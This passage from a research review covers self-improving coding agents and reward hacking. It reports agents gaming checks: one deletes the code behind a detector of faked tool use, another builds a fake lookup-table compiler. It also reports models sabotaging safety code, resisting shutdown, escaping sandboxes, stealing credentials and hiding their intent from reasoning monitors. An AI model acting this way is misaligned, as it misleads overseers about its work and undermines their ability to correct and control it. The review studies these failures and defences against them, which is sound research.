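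The gains carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scaffold evolved on SWE-bench raised the score from 19.0% to 59.5%. With o3-mini, it raised the score from 23.0% to 33.0%. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues treat both sets of results as evidence of generality, but the Polyglot scaffold may mostly have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

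Improvements transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than in the other direction. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. SWE-bench tasks often require changes to several files, while most Polyglot tasks require writing one. Tools developed for the harder editing tasks may help with the easier ones, but not the reverse. In another test, an agent evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other programming languages as one evolved on all the languages.

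The gains in general competence are confined to programming and are mostly in the scaffold that supports the model. Zhang and colleagues note that newer language models do well on current coding benchmarks with simpler scaffolds, so the same search might produce smaller gains with them.

### Whether a good programmer is a good improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parent agents partly by benchmark score, on the assumption that an agent that programs better will also edit itself better. Wang and colleagues, who developed the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that these scores only weakly predict how well an agent's descendants perform. After each search finished, they compared the score used to select each agent with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 would be perfect. For SICA, another self-editing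 coding agent, it was 0.444 on SWE-bench and 0.274 on Polyglot.

Such weak correlations are surprising because agents inherit their parent's code, so a high-scoring agent should tend to have high-scoring descendants even if it is bad at editing. Measurement error may be part of the explanation, since scores based on a few dozen tasks are noisy.

Wang and colleagues instead rate an agent by its *clade*, a biologist's word for an ancestor together with all its descendants:

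clade score = tasks solved by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

Suppose each agent is tested on 60 tasks. Agent A solves 30, and its three children solve 12, 15 and 9. Agent B solves only 24, but its children solve 30, 33 and 27. A's own score is higher, at 50% compared with 40%. The clade scores, which include the children's results, are 27.5% for A and 47.5% for B, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose B for further editing. When the team left out the test results most directly tied to the outcome they were predicting, clade scores had a correlation of 0.778 with the descendants' best results on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot.

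The team also proved that if a system knew exactly how good the best agent in each clade would eventually be, it could accept or reject changes as the original Gödel machine would. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The clade score only estimates how good the best agent will eventually be.

In a direct comparison, both systems started from the same agent and were allowed 800 task attempts each. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks, which is too small to show which search finds better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used much less computing time, 517 CPU-hours compared with 1,231. Some of this reduction came from editing and testing agents in parallel, and from stopping tests of weak agents early,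 which pooled scores make easier.

A longer run used all 500 tasks in the human-checked version of SWE-bench and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The team then tested the best agent it produced on 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search. That agent solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. SWE-agent, a leading scaffold designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same language model, one task fewer than the best agent.

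A clade score does not isolate an agent's skill at making improvements. The agent's descendants may do well because it edits well or because they inherited good code from it. Researchers need a swap test to separate these two explanations.

### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the prompts that o1 follows when looking for improvements, and agents cannot change them. Zhang and colleagues removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A *hyperagent* is a single program containing a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The archive remains, and people still set the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

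The first hyperagent was very simple. Its task agent passed each question to a language model and returned the reply. Its meta agent received the locations of the code and earlier results, the number of iterations left, and an instruction to modify anything it chose.

The team ran the system five times, for 100 iterations each, on two jobs at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on test tasks that the search did not use.

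| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, starting meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by people for each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

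The zeros for paper review exaggerate the gains. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so its score didn't measure how well the language model could judge papers. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5, so the improvement in judging papers is probably nearer to 0.2 than to 0.7.

The robot test gives better evidence that the agents learned something general. During the search, they wrote rewards for walking forward, but in the test they had to write one for raising the robot's torso as high as possible. Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump, while agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine often taught it only to stand tall. However, the overall difference between the two methods was not statistically significant for either job. The clearer advantage of hyperagents is that nobody had to customise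 them.

Zhang and colleagues call their measure of improvement skill, mentioned earlier, *improvement@k*. For a frozen meta agent M and a task agent A, it is

imp@k = test score of the best new task agent − test score of A

A meta agent M may produce up to k new task agents, starting from a task agent A and continuing from A's descendants. A separate set of validation tasks determines which new agent counts as the best. For example, if A is a grader that scores 0.40 and the best of 50 new graders scores 0.55, M's imp@50 is the difference, 0.15. A swap test runs two meta agents from the same A with the same k.

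On mathematics grading, the evolved meta agents reached the 0.620 reported earlier, while the starting meta agent had a median of 0.0 with the same grader. This is the best evidence so far that a self-improving system got better at making improvements and could apply that skill to a new kind of task.

The grader's format problem makes the size of this gain harder to interpret. When the team transferred only the evolved task agent and kept the original meta agent, the median gain was 0.100, but its confidence interval reached 0.560. With five runs, this means at least one run gained 0.560 or more without an improved meta agent. Such large jumps would be expected if most of the difficulty lay in getting the format right. The evolved meta agents may have been more reliable at noticing and fixing that problem, which is a real skill but a narrower one than designing better graders.

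Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to methods that any search could use. The evolved meta agents had written code to track scores across versions, and they kept notes on what had worked. One meta agent noted that version 55 had reviewed papers most accurately but rejected too many, while version 64 was better balanced, and it proposed combining their strengths. Removing the score tracking and the notes one at a time would show how much each contributed.

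Another experiment avoided the format problem by starting from ProofAutoGrader, a working grader designed by people. After 200 iterations with a transferred meta agent, its accuracy rose from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test tasks and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark. The average size of its grading errors hardly changed, falling from 0.178 to 0.175. These gains are much smaller than 0.620, though a grader that is already good has less room to improve.

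The team also tested whether gains would compound by letting transferred hyperagents keep editing their own meta agents for 200 iterations. The transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 on mathematics grading, compared with 0.610 for hyperagents that started from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier experience gave the transferred hyperagents a head start, but the others had nearly caught up by the end. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

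An editable meta agent gave no obvious advantage in coding. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain of about 18 points, compared with about 16 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. This is consistent with the idea that practice at coding tasks already trains an agent to edit its own code.

### A perfect score from a disabled detector

All these searches depend on the score. In a separate experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers used their system to correct a specific fault, and one agent disabled the means of detecting that fault.

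When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long history to read, it sometimes invented tool use, writing out a command and a plausible result as plain text without running anything. In one example, it described six tests passing in 0.001 seconds.

To detect invented tool use, the team had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it actually used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for not inventing tool use, then up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The highest possible average was 2.0.

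Over 150 iterations, one agent reached a score of 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls, and later versions removed invented results from the model's text when no tool had run. Another agent reached 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change the markers. The model could no longer copy them from its history, so the detector found nothing, but the model kept inventing tool use.

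This is reward tampering, because the agent altered the records that its evaluator relied on. The experiment does not establish a motive. A comment in the changed code describes the edit as a move to a "structured format", which could be ordinary tidying that happened to score well. The search would reward the edit in either case, and a developer who kept the highest-scoring agent would have kept the wrong one. The experiment is also not evidence of goal change, since nobody tested whether the agent behaved similarly on other tasks.

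The agents could not see the functions that checked for markers. The team found that such hacking was more frequent when agents could see them, but gave no figures. Hiding the functions did not prevent hacking in this case because the agent could edit the code that produced the markers. Recording tool calls outside the agent's program would have prevented this method.

### How often optimisation produces hollow gains

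A single case does not show how common the problem is, but researchers have measured it more systematically in agents that repeatedly edit programs other than themselves. These agents work in a similar loop to agents that rewrite their own code. They propose a change, run the tests and build on the versions that score well.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, covers thousands of runs with three leading models and five agent designs. In some runs, the agents tried to speed up kernels (small programs that do calculations on a graphics chip), and in others they tried to improve algorithms for difficult planning and optimisation problems. The agents saw one set of tests, and the researchers kept another set hidden to represent the real aim.

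In 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the algorithm runs, the visible score rose but the hidden one did not. The rate of this problem rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, though part of that rise could be selection noise. Whatever the cause, a developer who watched only the visible score would have thought the program was still improving.

The researchers also had agents criticise their own work, either at random moments or after a large jump in the visible score. This cut the hacking rate on kernels by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It did not consistently reduce hacking on the algorithm problems, and in some settings it made hacking more common.

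A fixed evaluator can limit self-improvement even when agents don't hack it. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from the University of Cambridge and its partners, describes self-editing agents that slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. The paper proposes a method for overcoming this limit.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, looked more closely at what goes wrong in large programs. Their benchmark has 30 tasks, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). Agents receive a full description of the program and visible tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests check combinations of the same features, as a real user would need them. The measure is

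gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, for example, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones under three different search strategies. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them. The gap also tended to be larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

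Further search did not reliably close the gap. In one run, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a computer. At one stage it produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table. The new "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored answer. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it and discarded the real compiler.

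Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records could not use columns that another part of the program had added.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad, because an agent that honestly tries to build a database but fails at the hard parts will also have a gap. To test one explanation, the researchers added visible tests of feature combinations. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to do better but the original visible tests hadn't required it to. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved. In those cases, the agents may have been unable to write a better program. Whatever the cause of the gap,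 a self-improving system can select a worse version because its visible score is high.

### AIDE² and selection on hidden results

Weco AI, the company behind SpecBench, also built AIDE², a system that improves an agent for AI research and development. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent edits code to raise a public score. The outer loop rewrites the agent and keeps a new version only if its final solutions do better on private data, and the agent never sees those private scores. Every version has the same dollar budget for each task, so none can win by spending more.

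In an eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 achieved by Weco's own product, which its engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the outer loop accepted two and four rewrites.

The final agent searches more widely than the starting agent. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried could descend from one early draft. The final agent keeps several approaches going and regularly tries a different approach on its best solution. It also reads a short summary of its past attempts instead of the full history. This made its prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter on the test benchmarks, which leaves money for more attempts at a fixed budget.

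Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in selection. The final agent matched or beat Weco's product on all four. One of the largest gains was on weather forecasting, a subject unlike any in the selection tasks. In all three forecasting runs, the final agent and the one accepted at step 47 made the same kind of change to the forecasting program. The starting agent and Weco's product each found a comparable solution at most once. This is good evidence of general competence in optimising code, although the human-engineered agent used for comparison was the company's own product.

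The evidence on improvement skill is weaker. Weco's product made every rewrite during the eight-day run, so the improver never changed. The team ran an "ignition test" to see whether an evolved agent could do that job better. The agent from step 47 and Weco's product each tried to improve identical copies of the step-47 agent, in three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were almost identical, at 0.780 and 0.782. The evolved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, while the product took about 40, but the runs varied too much for the team to draw a conclusion. They considered a larger test too expensive. The test also didn't include the starting agent as an improver, so it could not show whether improvement skill had risen by step 47.

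The run also reduced reward hacking, although the selection score did not measure it. The team asked the agents to speed up kernels, then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks and checked how much of the speed gain remained. The starting agent hacked in 21 of 38 cases (55%), the agent from step 47 in 15 (39%) and the final agent in 12 (32%). The overall fall is substantial, but the drop after step 47 could easily be chance. Weco's product hacked in 39% of cases.

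Choosing agents by private scores may have favoured those that didn't exploit the public ones. A simpler possibility is that hacking fell because one of the rewrites added a reminder to every code-writing prompt that hidden data would determine the score and that the model should prefer solutions that generalise. Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which rewrites reduced hacking. Running the starting agent with only that reminder would be an easy way to check whether the reminder alone reduces it.

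One other rewrite affected the evaluator. On one task, a fault in the private scoring script made every test case fail if any one did, and the final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it, and the patch does seem to make the score more accurate. But it would also have raised the agent's grade on that task, so it may account for part of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778, though not for the results on the four outside benchmarks. The patch also shows that the agent had some influence over the private scoring. An agent that can repair its evaluator may also be able to weaken it, and a rule that keeps whichever version scores higher would accept both changes.

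## Experiments on whether training for reward leads to tampering and wider misbehaviour

The agent that disabled a detector in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment is a single case from one search. To study how tampering arises, researchers have built small problems in which a learner can raise its score by changing the problem, and have trained language models on tasks whose scoring they knew to be faulty. The formal results on tampering concern agents that plan how to get more reward, but some of the learners in these experiments cannot plan.

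### An outer loop that favours changing the task

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether adding an outer loop can change what a learner does when its score stays the same. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. For example, a news service can predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its readers or by making them more predictable. Its designers probably want only the first, but a measure of accuracy rewards both.

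Their simplest test is a prediction problem with two random numbers, A and B. At each step, a learner guesses both numbers and then sees them, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero and the learner has no other information, so its best guess for each is zero. The problem has a loophole, because a guess above 0.5 for B makes A exactly zero at the next step.

Suppose that A and B normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always guesses zero has an average loss of 1 on each, or 2 in total. If it deliberately guesses wrong on B, always choosing a number just over 0.5, its loss on B rises to about 1.25, but it loses nothing on A from the second step on, so its total loss falls to about 1.25.

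Ordinary training does not exploit this loophole. Gradient descent moves each guess in the direction that would have reduced the loss on the numbers the learner has just seen. For B, that direction is towards zero on average. The calculation treats A as fixed, so it does not reward a guess for B that makes the next A easier to guess.

*Population-based training* adds an outer loop that can give this credit. It trains many learners in parallel, each on its own copy of the problem. Every few steps, it compares their latest scores, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies their learning rates. Because B is random, the learners' guesses keep moving, and some rise above 0.5 by chance. Those learners then face an easy A and score well, so the outer loop copies them. In large populations, the learners often ended up exploiting the loophole, although the loss had not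 changed. They almost never did so without the outer loop.

This is a form of reward tampering because the learner's guess alters the data that determine its score. It can happen without any plan or intention if the selection rule compares results after the tampering has had time to raise the score.

In a second test, a learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting raised its present reward by 0.5 but lowered its next one by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximise only the present reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect. A learner with that objective has no incentive to manipulate its surroundings for later gain. The learners defected under ordinary training but often cooperated under population-based training, especially in large populations with frequent comparisons.

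One reason is that the outer loop evaluates results over a longer period than the inner loop does. With a different outer loop, which maximised total reward over a chosen number of steps, cooperation appeared only when that number was greater than one. But population-based training produced some cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so its current reward tends to be high and selection favours it.

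An algorithm without an outer loop can fail in the same way, although an outer loop made the failure much easier to produce. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs when the team gave it an unusual starting point. Without that starting point, it always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the problem at every step. The benefit of a learner's sacrifice then goes to whichever learner takes its place, so selection no longer favours the sacrifice. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its normal level in both tests, except in small populations whose learners were compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

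The remedy failed in a more realistic experiment, which simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in that type, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Recommenders learned to predict clicks, and the outer loop compared 20 of them by accuracy every ten steps. Over 20 trials, recommenders with the outer loop became accurate sooner, but they also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained.

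A more accurate recommender might affect its users more even without the outer loop, so the team also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those with the outer loop had changed their users more when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below, perhaps because only a fairly good predictor can benefit from the change. Context swapping hardly reduced the effect. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the service become different over time, so a recommender moved to another copy has users who need different recommendations.

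The team built the loopholes into all three experiments, so the results do not show how often real tasks contain them. Population-based training also copies a learner's parameters, whereas many meta-learning methods change only how a learner learns and so control its behaviour less. The searches that rewrite coding agents are like population-based training because they select and copy whole agents.

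### Learners with goals of their own

Krueger and colleagues' prediction learner was only a pair of numbers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers what might happen if training produced something that pursues a goal. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters. If training produces a network that also runs such a search, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*. The network's internal objective is the *mesa-objective*, and the score used in training is the *base objective*.

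Mesa-optimization differs from meta-learning, in which designers deliberately train a network to be an optimizer, as they did with VeLO. A mesa-optimizer can arise unintentionally in training for any task, if running a search helps the network do the task. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective emerges from training and can be any objective that led to good scores there.

Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. If every door in training is red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent *pseudo-aligned* if its objective matches the base objective only on the training data. In an extreme case, which they call deceptive alignment, a mesa-optimizer understands the base objective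 and pursues it during training only as a means to its own ends. Its good behaviour in training would then be weak evidence of what it would do later.

These are arguments rather than experimental results, and behaviour alone cannot confirm them. A system can serve a purpose without searching for ways to achieve it, as a bottle cap does when it keeps water in a bottle. To show that a network is a mesa-optimizer, researchers would have to find the search and its objective inside the network.

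The closest experimental evidence concerns *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

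More varied training largely fixes this. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, although half were useless, because they had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself.

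It can also be hard to say what an agent's goal is. In the CoinRun agents, the actor, which chose moves, and the critic, which estimated how much reward would follow, had learned different substitutes for "get the coin". The critic gave its highest estimates at the wall where the level ended, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases, leaving the place the critic rated highest.

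The team also proposed a way to tell a wrong goal from mere incompetence. They compare how probable the agent's behaviour would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be under arbitrary rules of behaviour. In a simple grid, one agent walked to where the goal had been during training, and the method gave a probability above 99.9% that it was goal-directed. The probability was only about 7% for another agent, which had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

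These experiments show that an agent trained with a correct reward can still learn an unintended goal. They are not examples of reward hacking, because the agents scored badly in the new settings. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, since an agent can run to the right without searching through plans. The agents also had no self-improvement objective, but a self-improving system could face the same problem when it moves to new tasks, if two goals that previously earned the same score now earn different ones.

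### Reward hacking that spreads in language models

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model that learns one kind of cheating will try another. They trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes. In the early tasks it could earn rewards by agreeing with a user's politics, and in later ones by editing a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Then they gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward.

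The model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In 7 of the 45, it also changed a test that would have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 attempts. Milder hacking therefore led to some reward tampering that the model had not been trained to do, but the rate was very low even after a series of tasks designed to encourage it.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues tested whether training models to exploit scoring methods leads to wider misbehaviour. They trained models on about a thousand written examples of answers that exploit a stated scoring method. For instance, if a thank-you note was scored on how often it used phrases like "grateful", the example answer would be full of them. Although the tasks were harmless, one of the models, GPT-4.1, later gave some harmful advice and sometimes tried to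 avoid being shut down. The models had only imitated written examples, so the study could not show whether hacks that a model discovers for itself would have the same effect.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this under more realistic conditions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about possible hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on known hackable coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. One hack was to make a program exit early with a code that the testing software treated as success.

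When the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the rewarded tasks. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

Telling the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable in that setting reduced its other misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, though it still hacked nearly all the time. A likely explanation is that hacking against the designers' wishes teaches a model to behave like an agent that defies them, while hacking with permission does not. The instruction reduced goal change, but the hacked programs still did not work.

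Permission to reward hack may need to be in the training prompt itself to keep hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites a finding by Jose and Stastny that documents describing reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent this spread once a model had learned to hack.

Anthropic later tried this kind of training on a larger scale. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company trained a model of the same class as its Opus on many production environments with exploitable scoring. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), stole credentials and attacked other systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it complied with requests for help with weapons and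 ransomware.

These results meet much of the test for goal change, because the misbehaviour appeared in settings that had not rewarded it. But none of the models had a self-improvement objective, so the results apply to self-improving systems only if those systems also learn from scores they can hack.

### How far these experiments apply to ordinary training

In all of these language-model experiments, the researchers either demonstrated hacks to the models or chose tasks they knew were hackable. Developers normally try to remove such tasks. Anthropic's researchers described their reward-seeking model as a plausible proxy for what a real training run would produce without the company's usual efforts to prevent hacking. How well the experiments predict the results of ordinary training therefore depends on how many hackable tasks remain in it and whether occasional hacking is enough to cause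 wider misbehaviour.

Reports on recent training runs show that hackable tasks are common. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that earned rewards for fixing software by recovering the correct code from the project's history or from leftover copies. In an early run in one environment, agents did this in 12.33% of all attempts but in 42.84% of rewarded attempts. These figures imply that attempts with a hack were about five times as likely to earn a reward as those without. Under those conditions, training that reinforces rewarded behaviour would strongly favour hacking. The developers removed the leaks they found and protected the test files.

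Closing one loophole may lead agents to try another. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that when the developers stopped agents from finding answers in a project's history, the agents turned to the network. Agents also probed the training platform in 25 environments, in some cases by shutting down the software that ran their own commands. Those shutdowns gained them nothing because they ended the agents' sessions. The developers found no case of an agent obtaining credentials.

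Careful screening can keep the rate of hacking low. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports using agents to search for hacks before training, auditing attempts throughout the run, and setting the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. Confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of attempts. This figure counts only the hacks that the audits caught, and the report does not establish whether a rate this low prevents wider misbehaviour.

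In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a subtler effect in a run that nobody had designed to encourage hacking. This effect was *reward-seeking*, or acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

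To measure reward-seeking, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs. Copy 1 learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that the developer wants the alternative. Copy 2 learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = how often copy 1 uses the style − how often copy 2 uses it.

Suppose copy 1 uses the style 80% of the time and copy 2 uses it 30%. The gap is 50 points, so the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the developer's. A model that tended to follow the developer's preference would have a negative gap. The comparison needs an authority that disagrees with the grader, because otherwise a model might follow the grader's preference only as a guide to what the user wants.

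Højmark and colleagues applied this method to several checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while preferences between other authorities changed much less. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish the task without that tool.

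The method seems to measure what it is supposed to. The open model gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points in its original form and 86 points after reward-hacking training. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, but its developers had also judged that it learned hacking less thoroughly.

This is some of the best evidence that ordinary training can move a model towards pursuing reward, which Alex Turner had argued need not happen. However, it comes from a single run, before safety training. Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking. A model that seeks reward may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour, and a model can hack out of habit without considering the grader.

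Real incidents do not clearly show that training for reward causes misbehaviour. In 2026, Anthropic assessed four cases in which its models attacked real systems during security exercises that were supposed to be offline. It found that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, but it found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task. It could not identify a single cause in training. Such biased reasoning appeared in training transcripts, but it did not become more common during training, which it probably would have if rewards had directly encouraged it.

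### Whether good behaviour spreads too

If training on a narrow set of tasks can spread bad behaviour, it might also spread good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for the AI's choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

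A very different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked even better. A small set of these conversations reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Matching that result with examples like the test required 28 times as much text. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit, whereas training on examples like the test had not improved results on separate audits.

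The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, a Claude model had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also aimed to make the model harmless.

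The result may depend on the documents and on the training that follows. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given the same alignment training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after a model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI did no better than those trained on documents about misaligned AI. The benefit of this type of training is therefore hard to predict for a new model.

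Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in tasks that reward hacking. Khursheed and colleagues tested almost exactly this question on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. They wrote constitutions with five rules, including one never to game an evaluation, and taught each constitution to a copy of the model through documents, example answers and rewards for following the rules.

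Next they trained the models on coding tasks that rewarded hacking. They measured the effect with tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models that had learned the rules also learned to hack. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution during this training did not reduce the hacking, and it made little difference whether the constitution gave a deeper reason for its rules.

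The earlier training still had some effect on the written tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, which are unlike the coding tasks. On these, the models that had learned the rules hacked less than the original model. Good behaviour had spread to tasks where hacking was not rewarded, but it did not last when training rewarded hacking. A developer who wants to prevent hacking therefore still needs to correct the rewards.

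### Monitoring a model as it changes

Developers who cannot find every loophole in advance can use a second model to detect hacks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, on coding tasks. This could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions. But they found that training a model to satisfy such a monitor can teach it to hide its intentions.

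Even a perfect monitor may fail if developers use it in the wrong way. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes experiments with a small model, Qwen3-4B, that could pass coding tasks by overwriting the tests. The researchers used the correct labels to remove every hack from the training data, but hacking still emerged in 4 of 10 runs.

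The reason is that the researchers counted an attempt as a hack only if the model overwrote the tests and also failed to write a correct solution. If it overwrote the tests but solved the problem, the attempt stayed in the data and earned a reward, which strengthened the habit of overwriting tests. Attempts that did count as hacks were removed without a penalty, so removing them did not discourage the habit. The researchers then tried a stricter monitor to remove more of the correct solutions that overwrote tests, though it also removed many harmless attempts.

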